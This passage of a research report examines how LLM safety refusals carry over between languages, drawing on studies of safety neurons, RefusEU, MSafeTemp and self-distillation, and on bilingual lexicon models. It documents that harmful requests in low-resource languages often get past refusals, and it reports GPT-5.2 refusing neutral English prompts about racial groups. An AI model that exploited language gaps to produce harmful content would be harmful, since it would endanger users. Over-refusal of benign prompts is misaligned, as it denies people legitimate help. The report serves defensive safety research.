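Suppressing the shared components made the models answer more harmful requests, while suppressing random ones had little effect, which is good evidence of causation. But Zhang and colleagues overstate the effect of the shared neurons when they call it comparable to that of all the safety neurons. It was about a third as large in Qwen and a sixth as large in Llama. These comparisons are rough because the figures for all safety neurons also include English, but most of the effect seems to come from neurons outside the shared set.

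The pathways look more important. In Qwen, suppressing only the shared ones did slightly more damage than suppressing all of them, which is odd because the shared pathways are a subset. Suppressing more of the network may also make the model worse at giving usable harmful answers, though Miao and colleagues don't establish this.

Strengthening the components had the opposite effect. Both groups translated harmful requests and refusals into several languages and trained the models on them, but updated only the safety neurons or pathways found in English, which were less than 1% of the parameters. The share of MultiJail requests that Llama answered harmfully fell from 31.5% to 2.2% with the neuron method and from 31.9% to 5.0% with the pathway method.

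Much of this improvement came from the training examples, regardless of which parameters were trained. Llama's rate also fell to 13.1% when Zhang and colleagues trained randomly chosen neurons, and to 9.0% when Miao and colleagues trained random pathways. The choice of pathways mattered much more for Qwen. Training random pathways only reduced its rate from 28.1% to 26.9%, while training the safety pathways reduced it to 8.3%.

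Both groups also left one language at a time out of the training. When Zhang and colleagues left out Bengali, Llama's rates of harmful answers in Bengali on two tests still fell from 66% and 73% to 13% and 15%. Their tables are inconsistent about which starting rate belongs to which test, so the exact figures call for some caution. In Miao and colleagues' equivalent experiment, Gemma 2 9B's average rate on MultiJail in the left-out languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. If the models had only learned to refuse particular wordings in each training language, they should not have improved this much in a new one.

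*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) also reports that, in models that process both images and text, safety neurons overlapped only moderately between languages. Acting on those found in one language could still improve safety in others.

The suppression experiments show that languages share some of the components involved in refusal, but not that these components represent the meaning of harm. Both groups compared refused harmful requests with ordinary requests that received normal answers, so their method would also pick out components that help to write a refusal. This ambiguity matters because Kompella and Mahajan found that detecting harm and producing a refusal can be largely separate.

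### Where the protection is lost

The shared-meaning prediction is mostly accurate for languages in which a model already refuses reliably. For languages such as Tajik, a weaker version seems right, in which the model can use much of the same refusal mechanism but harmful requests often fail to activate it. Most of the evidence suggests that the failure occurs between recognising harm and refusing, since Aziz and colleagues restored many refusals by strengthening the signal of harm, as did Kompella and Mahajan.

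Some of the loss must occur because models, particularly small ones, fail to understand the request. Nawal and colleagues tested whether models could identify what a user wanted. Their four smallest models did so for 99.2% of requests in English, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. The larger open models and the commercial ones did so for 60.1% to 94.7%.

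A request can produce a detectable signal of harm even when the model understands it poorly. The model might recognize the word for a weapon or a drug but not what the user wants to do with it. That could be enough to classify the request as harmful, especially when the harmless requests used for comparison are about unrelated topics. The scores reported by Aziz and colleagues may therefore overstate how well the models understood the requests. This is less of a concern for Kompella and Mahajan, who used matched pairs.

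There is also some evidence that refusals can depend on English wording. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral prompts about different groups of people in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili. Race and ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts containing "Black person". Gemini refused none in either language. The study suggests that GPT-5.2 was reacting to English phrases rather than to meaning, though researchers could not inspect its internal activity.

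A refusal rule based on meaning could produce the same result. If Swahili prompts generally score lower along a shared direction, a harmless prompt that barely crosses the refusal threshold in English would fall below it in Swahili. To distinguish the two explanations, one could replace the suspect words in the English prompts while keeping the meaning. If the refusals disappeared, the wording would be the more likely cause.

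## Unequal links from first- and second-language words to meaning

In the models that Aziz and colleagues examined, harmful requests produced a weaker signal of harm in low-resource languages than in well-resourced ones. Similarly, words in a bilingual's weaker language tend to bring meanings to mind less readily. Psycholinguists have measured this imbalance many times since the early 1990s but still disagree about its cause. The cause matters for safety training because some explanations imply that a rule should carry over better from a strong language to a weak one, while others imply the opposite.

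### The Revised Hierarchical Model

Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart's Revised Hierarchical Model (1994) has one store of words for each language and a single store of concepts, with links of unequal strength between them. For an English speaker in her first year of Spanish, the link from *dog* to its concept is strong because she has used the word all her life, while the link from *perro* to the same concept is weak. But she learned *perro* as the Spanish for *dog*, so seeing *perro* readily brings *dog* to mind. The link from *dog* back to *perro* is weaker, so she finds it harder to recall the Spanish word from the English one.

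At this stage she understands *perro* by first translating it into *dog*. As *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* explains, the direct links from L2 words to concepts strengthen with proficiency, so she should need to translate less as her Spanish improves.

The model predicts that people translate by a different route in each direction. To go from Spanish into English, the learner can use the strong link between the words and hardly needs the meaning. To go from English into Spanish, she has to get from *dog* to the concept and then find *perro*. Translating into Spanish should therefore take longer and depend more on anything that makes concepts easier or harder to reach.

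Kroll and Stewart tested this in *Category interference in translation and picture naming* (1994). People name pictures more slowly when all the pictures come from one category, such as fruit, presumably because similar concepts compete. Kroll and Stewart had fluent Dutch–English bilinguals translate word lists that were either grouped by category or mixed. Grouping slowed translation from Dutch into English, their L2, but not from English into Dutch. Translation into Dutch was also faster overall, as the model predicts.

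In *Transfer Between Picture Naming and Translation* (Sholl, Sankaranarayanan and Kroll, 1995), English–Spanish bilinguals named pictures and then translated words, some of which stood for things they had just named. Naming a picture helped them translate the matching word from English into Spanish, but not from Spanish into English. If naming a picture makes its concept easier to reach, only translation that passes through the concept should benefit.

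### Does translation into L1 bypass meaning?

Other experiments from the same years suggest that meaning matters in both directions of translation. De Groot, Dannenburg and van Hell (1994), in *Forward and Backward Word Translation by Bilinguals*, found that properties related to meaning, such as how easily a person can picture the thing, affected how well bilinguals translated words into both L1 and L2. The effect was somewhat larger into L2, while familiarity with the words seemed to matter more into L1. The differences between directions were generally small over the whole set of words, but larger for some groups, particularly words that look different in the two languages.

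La Heij, Hooglander and colleagues (1996) tested the model more directly in *Nonverbal Context Effects in Forward and Backward Word Translation*. In four experiments, bilinguals translated words shown with a colour or a picture. If translation into L1 mostly bypasses concepts, a picture related in meaning to the word should affect it less than it affects translation into L2. La Heij and colleagues found no such difference, and if anything the picture or colour affected translation into L1 more.

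These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kroll and Stewart. But the evidence that people bypass meaning consists largely of effects that failed to appear, and an experiment can miss a small effect for many reasons. Effects that do appear, such as those in the experiments of La Heij and colleagues, are harder to dismiss. La Heij and colleagues propose that people translate mostly through concepts in both directions, and that L1 words activate concepts more easily than L2 words do. This account keeps the unequal links to meaning but gives links between words a much smaller role than the Revised Hierarchical Model does.

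### Words too brief to notice

In masked translation priming, participants don't have to translate anything. They see a row of symbols on a screen, then a word (the prime) for about a twentieth of a second, and then a string of letters (the target). They decide whether the target is a real word, a task called lexical decision, and usually don't notice the prime. If Dutch–English bilinguals accept *girl* as a word faster after *meisje*, its Dutch translation, than after *koffie* ("coffee"), then *meisje* has primed *girl*.

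Early experiments consistently found that L1 primes sped up responses to L2 targets, but most found no effect in the other direction. *Non-cognate translation priming in masked priming lexical decision experiments* (Wen and van Heuven, 2016) cites an earlier count in which only 8 of 21 experiments found significant priming from L2 to L1. The average effect was 9 milliseconds from L2 to L1 and 41 milliseconds from L1 to L2.

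The imbalance is a problem for the Revised Hierarchical Model. Its strongest word-to-word links run from L2 to L1, so if priming worked through these links, *girl* should prime *meisje* more than *meisje* primes *girl*. Experiments show the reverse, as Schoonbaert, Duyck and colleagues (2009) point out in *Semantic and translation priming from a first language to a second and back*, and they therefore explain priming entirely through meaning.

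### Three explanations of the imbalance

In 2001, Jiang and Forster proposed the episodic hypothesis, that bilinguals store the words of their two languages in different kinds of memory. L1 words are in lexical memory, the mental dictionary people use to recognise words, while L2 words learned later in life are in episodic memory, which otherwise stores particular events. If so, an L2 prime can't help someone recognise an L1 word. *L2-L1 Translation Priming Effects in a Lexical Decision Task* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2018) describes the experiment behind this idea. Chinese–English bilinguals studied a list of Chinese words, then had to say which words in a new list they had studied. A hidden English translation made them faster only for the studied words, which they had to identify by remembering an event.

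Finkbeiner, Forster and colleagues (2004), in *The role of polysemy in masked semantic and translation priming*, proposed the Sense Model instead. They assumed that people know more senses of an L1 word than of its L2 translation. An L1 prime can therefore activate most of what an L2 target means, but an L2 prime activates too little of an L1 target's meaning to help.

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested the idea within a single language. The English word *head* has many senses, including the top of the body and the leader of a company, while *skull* has few. In lexical decision, *head* primed *skull*, but not the reverse. An imbalance between L1 and L2 might therefore have little to do with language itself. They also found that priming between L1 and L2 worked in both directions when people judged whether a word belonged to a category, instead of whether it was a word. They suggest that the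 category limits which senses matter, so even an L2 prime can activate enough of them.

The third explanation is a version of de Groot's distributed account, in which words share features of meaning. Schoonbaert and colleagues illustrate it with the Dutch *smaak*, which activates six features, and its English translation *taste*, which activates four. The two words share three features, so a Dutch prime activates three of the four features of *taste* (75%), while an English prime activates three of the six features of *smaak* (50%). On this account, priming should occur in both directions but be weaker from L2 to L1.

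To test it, Schoonbaert and colleagues used the same target words in all their experiments with Dutch–English bilinguals. The primes were either translations of the targets or words only related in meaning, such as *jongen* ("boy") before *girl*. The table gives the priming effects in milliseconds and the time from the start of the prime to the start of the target.

| Type of prime | Time to target | From L1 to L2 | From L2 to L1 |
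|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 250 ms | 100 | 28 |
| Translation | 100 ms | 19 | 12 |
| Related word | 250 ms | 23 | 12 |
| Related word | 100 ms | 4 (not significant) | 8 |

Words in each language primed words in the other. The imbalance was clear for translations but too small to distinguish from chance for related words. The distributed account predicts a smaller imbalance for related words because they share fewer features than translations do. Priming between related words also counts against an explanation based on direct links between translations, because *boy* is not a translation of *meisje* and so has no such link to it.

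### What 64 experimental results show

Wen and van Heuven combined 64 results from 24 studies, leaving out cognates. They converted each result to an effect size, d = t/√n, because participants' speed and variability differ between laboratories. Here t is the test statistic for a difference between two conditions, and n is the number of participants. For such experiments, d is in effect the average speed-up divided by how much the speed-up varied between participants.

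Wen and van Heuven found an average priming effect size of 0.86 from L1 to L2 and 0.31 from L2 to L1. Chance is very unlikely to explain either effect or the difference between them. The L2-to-L1 effect counts against the episodic hypothesis and the Sense Model as originally stated, because both predict no priming in that direction in lexical decision. The distributed account predicts the observed pattern. The Sense Model could predict it too if activating some of a word's senses gave some help, instead of none until a certain proportion was active, but it would then be hard to tell from the distributed account.

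The small effect from L2 to L1 also explains why so many experiments did not detect it. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs about 10 participants if the effect size is 0.86 and 66 if it is 0.31. None of the earlier translation experiments that Schoonbaert and colleagues list had more than 52 participants.

The number of words in an experiment also explained about three quarters of the real variation among the results from L2 to L1. Under Wen and van Heuven's regression, the expected effect is about 0.22 with 16 words per condition and 0.67 with 60. With more words, each person's average is less noisy, which raises the effect size even if the speed-up in milliseconds stays the same. So the two averages show which direction has the larger effect, but little about the size of the difference in meaning. They don't mean that an L2 word activates 36% as much meaning as an L1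 word.

Wen and van Heuven included no unpublished experiments, so their average priming effects may be too high. This is probably less of a problem here than in many fields, because researchers published null results for L2-to-L1 priming for years and built theories on them.

### Practice, time and which language came first

If the imbalance comes from less experience with L2, it should shrink as people get better at the language. Lee and colleagues review studies in which it decreased or disappeared in people fluent in both languages. In one of them, by Nakayama and colleagues, highly proficient Japanese–English bilinguals showed priming from L2 to L1, but less proficient ones did not. *Effects of Directionality on Interpreting Performance* reports that differences between directions in translation and interpreting also tend to decrease as L2 proficiency increases.

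The meta-analysis couldn't test this because only two of its 24 studies gave detailed, objective information on how well participants knew their L2. In 2024, *Number of translations and translation direction in masked translation priming* still called the evidence on priming from L2 to L1 inconclusive for people with one dominant language.

An L2 word might also activate its full meaning, but more slowly. In BIA+, less familiar words take longer to become active, so a 50-millisecond prime may not allow enough time. Lee and colleagues tested Korean speakers with low English proficiency, showing them an English prime for 50 milliseconds before a Korean word. When the Korean word appeared 150 milliseconds after the start of the prime, they responded in 529 milliseconds after a translation and 539 after an unrelated word, a significant difference. When it appeared after 60 milliseconds, there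 was no significant priming.

That supports an explanation based on speed, although a significant result in one experiment and a null result in another don't establish that the two differ. The meta-analysis offers less support, because neither the duration of the prime nor the time before the target explained why results from L2 to L1 varied. But those results came from different people and different languages, which could easily hide an effect of timing.

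The difference between weaker and slower activation may matter less for language models than for people. A model passes every request through the same number of layers, whatever the language. If processing the meaning of words in a poorly learned language took more layers, the model might have fewer left to act on that meaning, but this is a guess.

Another difficulty is that most people in these experiments learned their stronger language first. *Language dominance and order of acquisition affect auditory translation priming* notes that learning order and language strength can't be separated in most people who learn an L2 late. It therefore tested heritage speakers, who grow up with a family language that differs from the one around them and often becomes their weaker language. Both order and strength affected priming. If some of the imbalance in people comes from order, models that learn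 their languages together should show less of it.

### Fifteen years of service

Brysbaert and Duyck (2010) argued for abandoning the Revised Hierarchical Model in *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model*, part of an exchange in *Bilingualism: Language and Cognition* about whether to keep the model. They saw little evidence that bilinguals store the words of each language separately or can search one language without activating the other. They also argued that links that make each word activate its translation would probably interfere with reading, because recognising a word requires selecting it over its competitors.

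Brysbaert and Duyck's other objections concern meaning. L2 words have stronger links to concepts than the model allows, and there is good evidence that some features of meaning depend on the language while others do not, so a single shared store is too simple. They thought the model would be difficult to repair and recommended starting instead from working computer models of how people read one language and extending them to two.

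Kroll, van Hell and colleagues (2010), in *The Revised Hierarchical Model*, replied that the model needed revision but still addressed how a learner attaches new words to meanings and how a person's history of learning affects the result. Its rivals, which are models of word recognition, leave this out because they describe how a person identifies words they already know. Kroll and colleagues also described the model as mainly one of word production, so much of the evidence from reading would count less against it.

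A further reply, *Models as hypothesis generators and models as roadmaps* (Brysbaert, Verreyt and Duyck, 2010), classified 166 empirical articles that cited the model by how they had used it, leaving out papers by anyone involved in the dispute. About half concerned perception, so if the model applied only to production, many researchers had misunderstood it.

| Claim of the model | Articles supporting it | Articles against it | Articles only mentioning it |
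|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 differ in how people process them | 29 | 25 | 10 |
| Processing changes as L2 improves | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| Both languages share a store of concepts | 8 | 1 | 4 |

This count gives a small, badly run study the same weight as a large, careful one, and the articles on the first claim tested several different versions of it. Even so, almost no evidence contradicted the claims that the comparison with language models most depends on, which are that the two languages share concepts and that links strengthen with experience. Studies contradicted the model's account of how the two languages differ nearly as often as they supported it.

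Researchers still take the model seriously. A 2024 replication, *Mental representation of words and concepts in late multilingualism*, tested German speakers with advanced English and added abstract words to the original design. It largely confirmed the model's predictions about routes and response times in each direction. A second experiment, with non-native speakers of German, suggests that the model also applies between languages learned after the first. That would make the comparison with language models more apt, because they have no native language in the human sense.

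Some researchers use the model partly because they lack a better alternative. *Translation direction and word familiarity in word translation*, a brain-imaging study of Japanese learners of English, acknowledges that results on translation direction are inconsistent, but still uses the model because the alternatives based on bilingual interactive activation assume that both languages use the same script.

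### The exposure prediction

None of the researchers in this dispute wrote about refusals, so the prediction here is this report's inference from their work. If bilinguals connect words to concepts less reliably in a language they have less experience with, then a model's safety training should work less well in languages that make up less of its training data.

The decline could be abrupt. If a model refuses whenever the signal of harm is at least half as strong as in English, a language that carries 80% of the signal would be as well protected as English, while one that carries 40% would have almost no protection. Real requests vary in how clearly harmful they are, which would make the drop less abrupt, but protection should still change little at first as exposure falls and then drop quickly.

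The refusal rates of small open models roughly fit this pattern. The models rarely complied in most well-resourced languages and complied very often in the least-resourced ones. The main exceptions are Grok, which did worse in English than in Bengali, and Llama, which often complied in Japanese and Korean.

The refusal rates only weakly support any theory of the bilingual lexicon that predicts them, because nearly everyone would expect a model to do worse in languages that are rare in its training data. The languages with the most text also tend to get the most safety training, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

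The Revised Hierarchical Model predicts a decline in protection less clearly than the distributed account does. If a language model understood Swahili as a learner does, by translating it into first-language words, it would keep its protection as long as it could translate the request internally. The distributed account has no translation step, so a Swahili word that activates few features produces a weaker signal. The weaker signal that Aziz and colleagues measured in low-resource languages fits that account a little better, although a poor internal translation could also weaken the signal.

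### The direction prediction

Developers could train one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests in English and another in Swahili, then test each in the other language. The priming experiments seem to imply that the English training should carry over better, since L1 primes have the larger effect, but this depends on which part of safety training corresponds to the prime.

Take an English word that activates ten features of meaning and a Swahili translation that activates four of those ten. In a priming experiment, the effect depends on how much of the target's meaning the prime has already activated:

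priming = shared features / features of the target

An English prime activates all four features of the Swahili word, while a Swahili prime activates only four of the English word's ten features. If the prime stands for the language of training and the target for the language of testing, training in English should transfer to Swahili better than training in Swahili transfers to English.

Safety training isn't much like a prime, however. A prime leaves some activity behind for a fraction of a second, whereas training makes a lasting change to the model's parameters. When a Swahili request arrives, no English word has just activated its features. It seems more realistic to assume that training ties the refusal to whatever features were active at the time. What matters then is how much of the rule a new request activates:

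activation of the rule = shared features / features active in training

A rule learned in English depends on ten features, and a Swahili request activates only four of them, or 40%. A rule learned in Swahili depends on four features, and an English request activates all four. The two formulas divide the four shared features by different numbers, which reverses the prediction.

| Trained in | Tested in | Training language as prime | Rule tied to active features |
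|---|---|---|---|
| English | Swahili | 4/4 = 100% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Swahili | English | 4/10 = 40% | 4/4 = 100% |

The answer can also depend on the amount of training. Suppose each training example adds one unit of strength to the link between every active feature and refusal. After one example in English, an English request scores 10 and a Swahili request scores 4. After one example in Swahili, only four features have links, so requests in either language score 4. With equal training, transfer is therefore the same in both directions.

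The imbalance in favour of Swahili appears only if developers train each copy of the model until it refuses equally well in its own training language. For Swahili requests to score 10, each of the four links needs a strength of 2.5. English requests then also score 10, whereas Swahili requests score 4 after English training. An experimenter who used the same number of examples in each language could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who trained both copies to the same refusal rate.

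A rule that transfers fully from Swahili to English could still be too broad. Suppose the four features that the Swahili word for *kill* activates include "brings something to an end" but not "the victim is alive". A model trained on that word might refuse plainly murderous requests in English and also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. A rule learned in English would be more precise because the English word activates more features. Better transfer from the weaker language might therefore come with more refusals of harmless requests.

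The links between words in the Revised Hierarchical Model suggest the opposite prediction. A refusal tied to English words would still protect users of Swahili, because Swahili words would activate the English ones, as in Weinreich's subordinate arrangement. Training in Swahili would do little for English if it tied refusal to Swahili words, since an English request would have to activate those words through the weaker link from L1 to L2. This possibility deserves some weight, given evidence from Schut and colleagues that many models work in a space centred on English.

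All these examples also assume that every feature matters equally, but training on harmful and harmless requests should favour the features that distinguish them. If those are the four that both languages activate, English training would transfer fully and the imbalance would disappear. If they are among the six that Swahili lacks, English training would hardly transfer.

Research on bilinguals therefore gives good reason to test transfer in both directions, but not to expect transfer to be stronger in one of them. A fair test would train copies of one model on the same requests, translated into a different language for each copy. It would then compare the copies on harmful and harmless requests, both after equal training and after each had reached the same refusal rate in its training language.

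## Safety training in one language, tested in others

To test how far safety training carries over between languages, researchers can train a model in one chosen language and then measure how it behaves in others. Outsiders can't measure this from refusal rates in finished models, because they rarely know which languages the training included.

### Two results from 2024

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, trained models on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, in high-resource languages (those with more digital text) and low-resource ones. Training in high-resource languages made the models safer, but training in low-resource languages hardly helped. They concluded that the bottleneck is pretraining. On this view, safety examples in a language do little good if the model saw little of that language in pretraining.

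Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found strong transfer in a different task. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. All 24,576 pairs were in English, and each contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They had the models continue about 1,000 provocative openings in each of 17 languages, 25 times per opening. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The smaller drop may reflect the training method, which updated less than 2% of Llama's parameters.

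Li and colleagues traced much of the effect in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 neurons. These neurons responded to toxic openings in many languages, and some of them promoted related words in several languages at once. English training made them less active in all 17 languages. When the researchers directly reduced the same neurons' activity, average toxicity fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that training in one language can change behaviour in others through shared components, as the shared-meaning prediction requires.

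The benefit still varied between languages. Li and colleagues checked how often mGPT's internal vectors matched a sentence to its English translation, using 200 sentences in each language. Languages that did better on this test also had larger drops in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73. Spanish, Dutch and their close relatives gained most, and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech gained least. Those four also had the least pretraining text, which fits the exposure prediction. But the languages that gained most are also most like English, so the experiment can't separate the effect of exposure from that of similarity.

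Avoiding toxic words probably transfers between languages more easily than refusing does. A model that continues an insult only has to choose milder words, while a model that refuses has to work out what the user wants and then decline to help. Li and colleagues contrast their result with the limited transfer that earlier researchers found for refusals.

### Twelve languages against one another

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested refusals directly. They built RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages that pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. Language models wrote the requests separately in each language to cover 14 categories of harm.

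The researchers started from copies of Llama 3.1 whose refusals had been disabled by removing the refusal direction. The 8B copy gave harmful answers to 59% of the test requests, averaged over the 12 languages. For each language, they used DPO with 2,889 training pairs to teach this copy to refuse again in that language alone, then tested each of the resulting models on 1,400 new requests per language. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer for six of the 12 languages.

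| Trained in | Tested in English | French | Portuguese | Polish | Lithuanian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.7 | 49.7 | 70.2 | 79.0 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| English | 0.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Portuguese | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 20.9 | 26.1 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 8.8 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
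| Latvian | 35.0 | 12.3 | 22.1 | 33.0 | 18.0 | 8.1 |

Training in any of the languages reduced harmful answers in all the others. English was the best language to train in, with an average of 2.7% harmful answers across the other eleven, and Latvian was the worst, with 22.0%. English training reduced harmful answers in Latvian slightly more than Latvian training did. It also did better than same-language training in six other languages, though some of those differences are small enough to be chance.

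Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's safety training gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the English requests and 34.6% of the Latvian ones. The copy retrained only on English pairs gave harmful answers to 0.9% in English and 6.2% in Latvian. English training can therefore leave a smaller gap between the two languages than Meta's training did. But the training and test requests came from the same process, so the gap might be larger on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

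Krasnodębska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that English training alone is not enough, even for the same categories of harm. That conclusion rests mainly on results from the larger model. The next table gives the average percentage of harmful answers in six well-resourced languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and in the other six (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

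| Training languages | Training pairs | 8B, well-resourced six | 8B, other six | 70B, well-resourced six | 70B, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Well-resourced six | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

After English-only training, 19.8% of the 70B model's answers in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak were harmful, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all twelve languages. In the less-resourced languages, the 8B model did better with English-only training than with training in all twelve. This reversal is hard to explain, because a larger model should have better links between languages. The researchers offer no explanation, and they report only one run of each kind, so part of the reversal may be due to chance.

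*AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) reports less encouraging results for English and Italian. Wu and Brandao trained small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on example answers, either in English alone or in both languages. Training in English sometimes failed to make the models safer in Italian and made some less safe. Adding Italian examples didn't reliably help, and bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other remedies, such as adding instructions to the prompt. In RefusEU, by contrast, English training cut harmful answers in Italian from 64.3% to 2.9%. One possible reason for the difference is that RefusEU used DPO, which gives the model a bad answer to avoid as well as a good one to imitate. Another is that the RefusEU models had lost refusals that they could relearn, whereas Wu and Brandao's models started with whatever safety training their developers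 had given them.

### Does training transfer better from strong to weak?

The RefusEU results are directly relevant to both versions of the prediction about direction. One version is that transfer is better from a strong language to a weak one, as in priming. The other is that a rule learned in the weak language holds just as well in the strong one.

English and Latvian fit the first version. After training in English, 6.2% of answers in Latvian were harmful, while after training in Latvian, 35.0% of answers in English were. English training also left the lower rate in its pairings with ten of the eleven other languages, all except French. The disabled model began with more harmful answers in English than in most of the other languages, which exaggerates the difference. After dividing each result by its starting rate, German and Italian are about even with English, but English still has a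 clear advantage over the remaining eight of those ten.

The results count against the second version even when the models refuse about equally well in their training languages. After training in Portuguese, the model gave harmful answers to 4.9% of Portuguese requests and 5.3% of English ones. After training in Lithuanian, it gave harmful answers to 5.0% of Lithuanian requests but 26.6% of English ones. If refusal had depended only on features that Lithuanian words activate, English words should have activated the same features and triggered refusal too.

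The results don't support a general rule that safety training transfers better from strong languages to weak ones than the other way around. After training in German, Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, an average of 19.3% of answers in Lithuanian and Latvian were still harmful. After training in Lithuanian or Latvian, 17.5% of answers in those four languages were still harmful. The imbalance seems to come mainly from English and French, rather than from how well the model knows each language.

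English may have an advantage because the original Llama learned to refuse mostly from English examples. Removing the refusal direction might have left much of that learning in place, and English training may simply restore it. The advantage would also fit evidence that many models work in a space centred on English. Neither explanation accounts for French, and neither has much to do with how many features a word activates. Testing models that never had safety training would help distinguish the two explanations.

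Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, also compared two strong languages. They used either English or Chinese as the source of safe behaviour for Qwen 3 8B, which handles both well, and tested the result in ten languages. With English as the source, 10.0% of answers were unsafe or unusable, slightly fewer than the 11.8% with Chinese.

The main gap in the evidence is in weaker languages. RefusEU includes no language with as little digital text as Swahili or Yoruba; Latvian, for example, has far more. The most informative missing experiment would be to train a model to refuse only in Swahili and then test it in English. Shen and colleagues did train in low-resource languages, but if their models learned little from that training, the results can't show how well a properly learned rule would transfer.

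### Training for the same behaviour in every language

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to make a model behave similarly in different languages without requiring a full set of safety examples for each. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), *multilingual reward gap optimization* (MPO) makes the strength of a model's preference for safe answers over unsafe ones in low-resource languages resemble its strength in a well-resourced language such as English. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, a method by Bu and colleagues instead adds a penalty when the model's internal vectors for different languages point in different directions, and it needs no example answers in the target languages.

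Qin and colleagues use a model as its own teacher. If a training request is in Bengali, the student is the model given only that request, and the teacher is a frozen copy that also receives the English version, with instructions to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, so nobody has to write or translate an answer.

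Some tokens matter more than others, since the first few words often decide whether an answer becomes a refusal. Qin and colleagues therefore weight the difference between student and teacher at each token t:

w(t) = [1 − H(t) / log 32] × [1 − p(t)]

H(t) is the entropy, or spread, of the teacher's probabilities over its 32 most likely next tokens. It is 0 when the teacher puts all its probability on one token and log 32 when all 32 are equally likely. p(t) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's most likely token. The weight is 0.9 if the teacher puts all its probability on a token to which the student gives only 0.1, and 0 if both put all their probability on the same token.

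They trained Llama 3 8B on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested it in those four languages and six others. The table compares their method with DPO, MPO and training on example answers. The first three columns give the percentage of unsafe or unusable answers, and the last gives accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test. The training included neither Swahili nor Javanese.

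| Method | All ten languages | Swahili | Javanese | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.2 | 69.5 | 39.4 | 48.2 |
| Example answers | 8.5 | 50.8 | 6.4 | 17.7 |
| DPO | 8.4 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 41.5 |
| MPO | 11.8 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 47.9 |
| Self-teaching | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 48.2 |

The fall in Swahili from 69.5% to 4.1% is strong evidence that safety training can carry over to a low-resource language it never included. Most of the fall came from the teaching set-up and only a little from the weights, since the ten-language average was still 3.3% without them. The method depends on the model already being safe in English and on accurate translations of the requests.

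Neuwinger and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale with MSafeTemp, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. They replaced the harmful phrases in English requests with blanks, translated the templates, and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms. They trained three open models on example answers in 44 languages, then with DPO, and tested them in 16 languages left out of training. Harmful answers fell from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 11.0% to 2.3% for the Swiss model Apertus 8B, and from 15.1% to 3.3% for Olmo 3 7B. The rates in the languages used for training were only slightly lower.

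Some of the 16 languages left out of the training are very similar to languages that were included. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, which were both in the training. Zulu and Hausa had no such close relative there, and Apertus improved only from 12.4% to 9.7% and from 11.1% to 6.9% in them, respectively. The average for all 16 languages therefore probably overstates the benefit for languages unlike those in the training.

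Comparisons between such methods can also depend on which judge scores the answers. Neuwinger and colleagues retested a public version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with MPO and found no benefit. It gave harmful answers to 3.9% of non-English requests in MultiJail, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama. But Qin and colleagues, who used a different judge and also counted unusable answers, found that MPO nearly halved the rate for the older Llama 3 8B on the same test. Neuwinger and colleagues warn that their figures can't be compared with published MultiJail results. An improvement would be much harder to detect with a judge that finds so few harmful answers before MPO training.

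### The language of a model's reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the user writes in another language. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested whether better reasoning would be enough to protect those users. They gave Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 4 12B harmful requests in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali, but replaced each model's reasoning with what it had written for the English version of the same request.

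The replacement made almost no difference. The rate of harmful answers fell from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma. The reasoning was often safe. In Nepali, Qwen reasoned safely and then gave an unsafe answer on 6.7% of the MultiJail requests, compared with less than 0.5% in English. On a second set of requests, this happened 14.0% of the time in Nepali and never in English.

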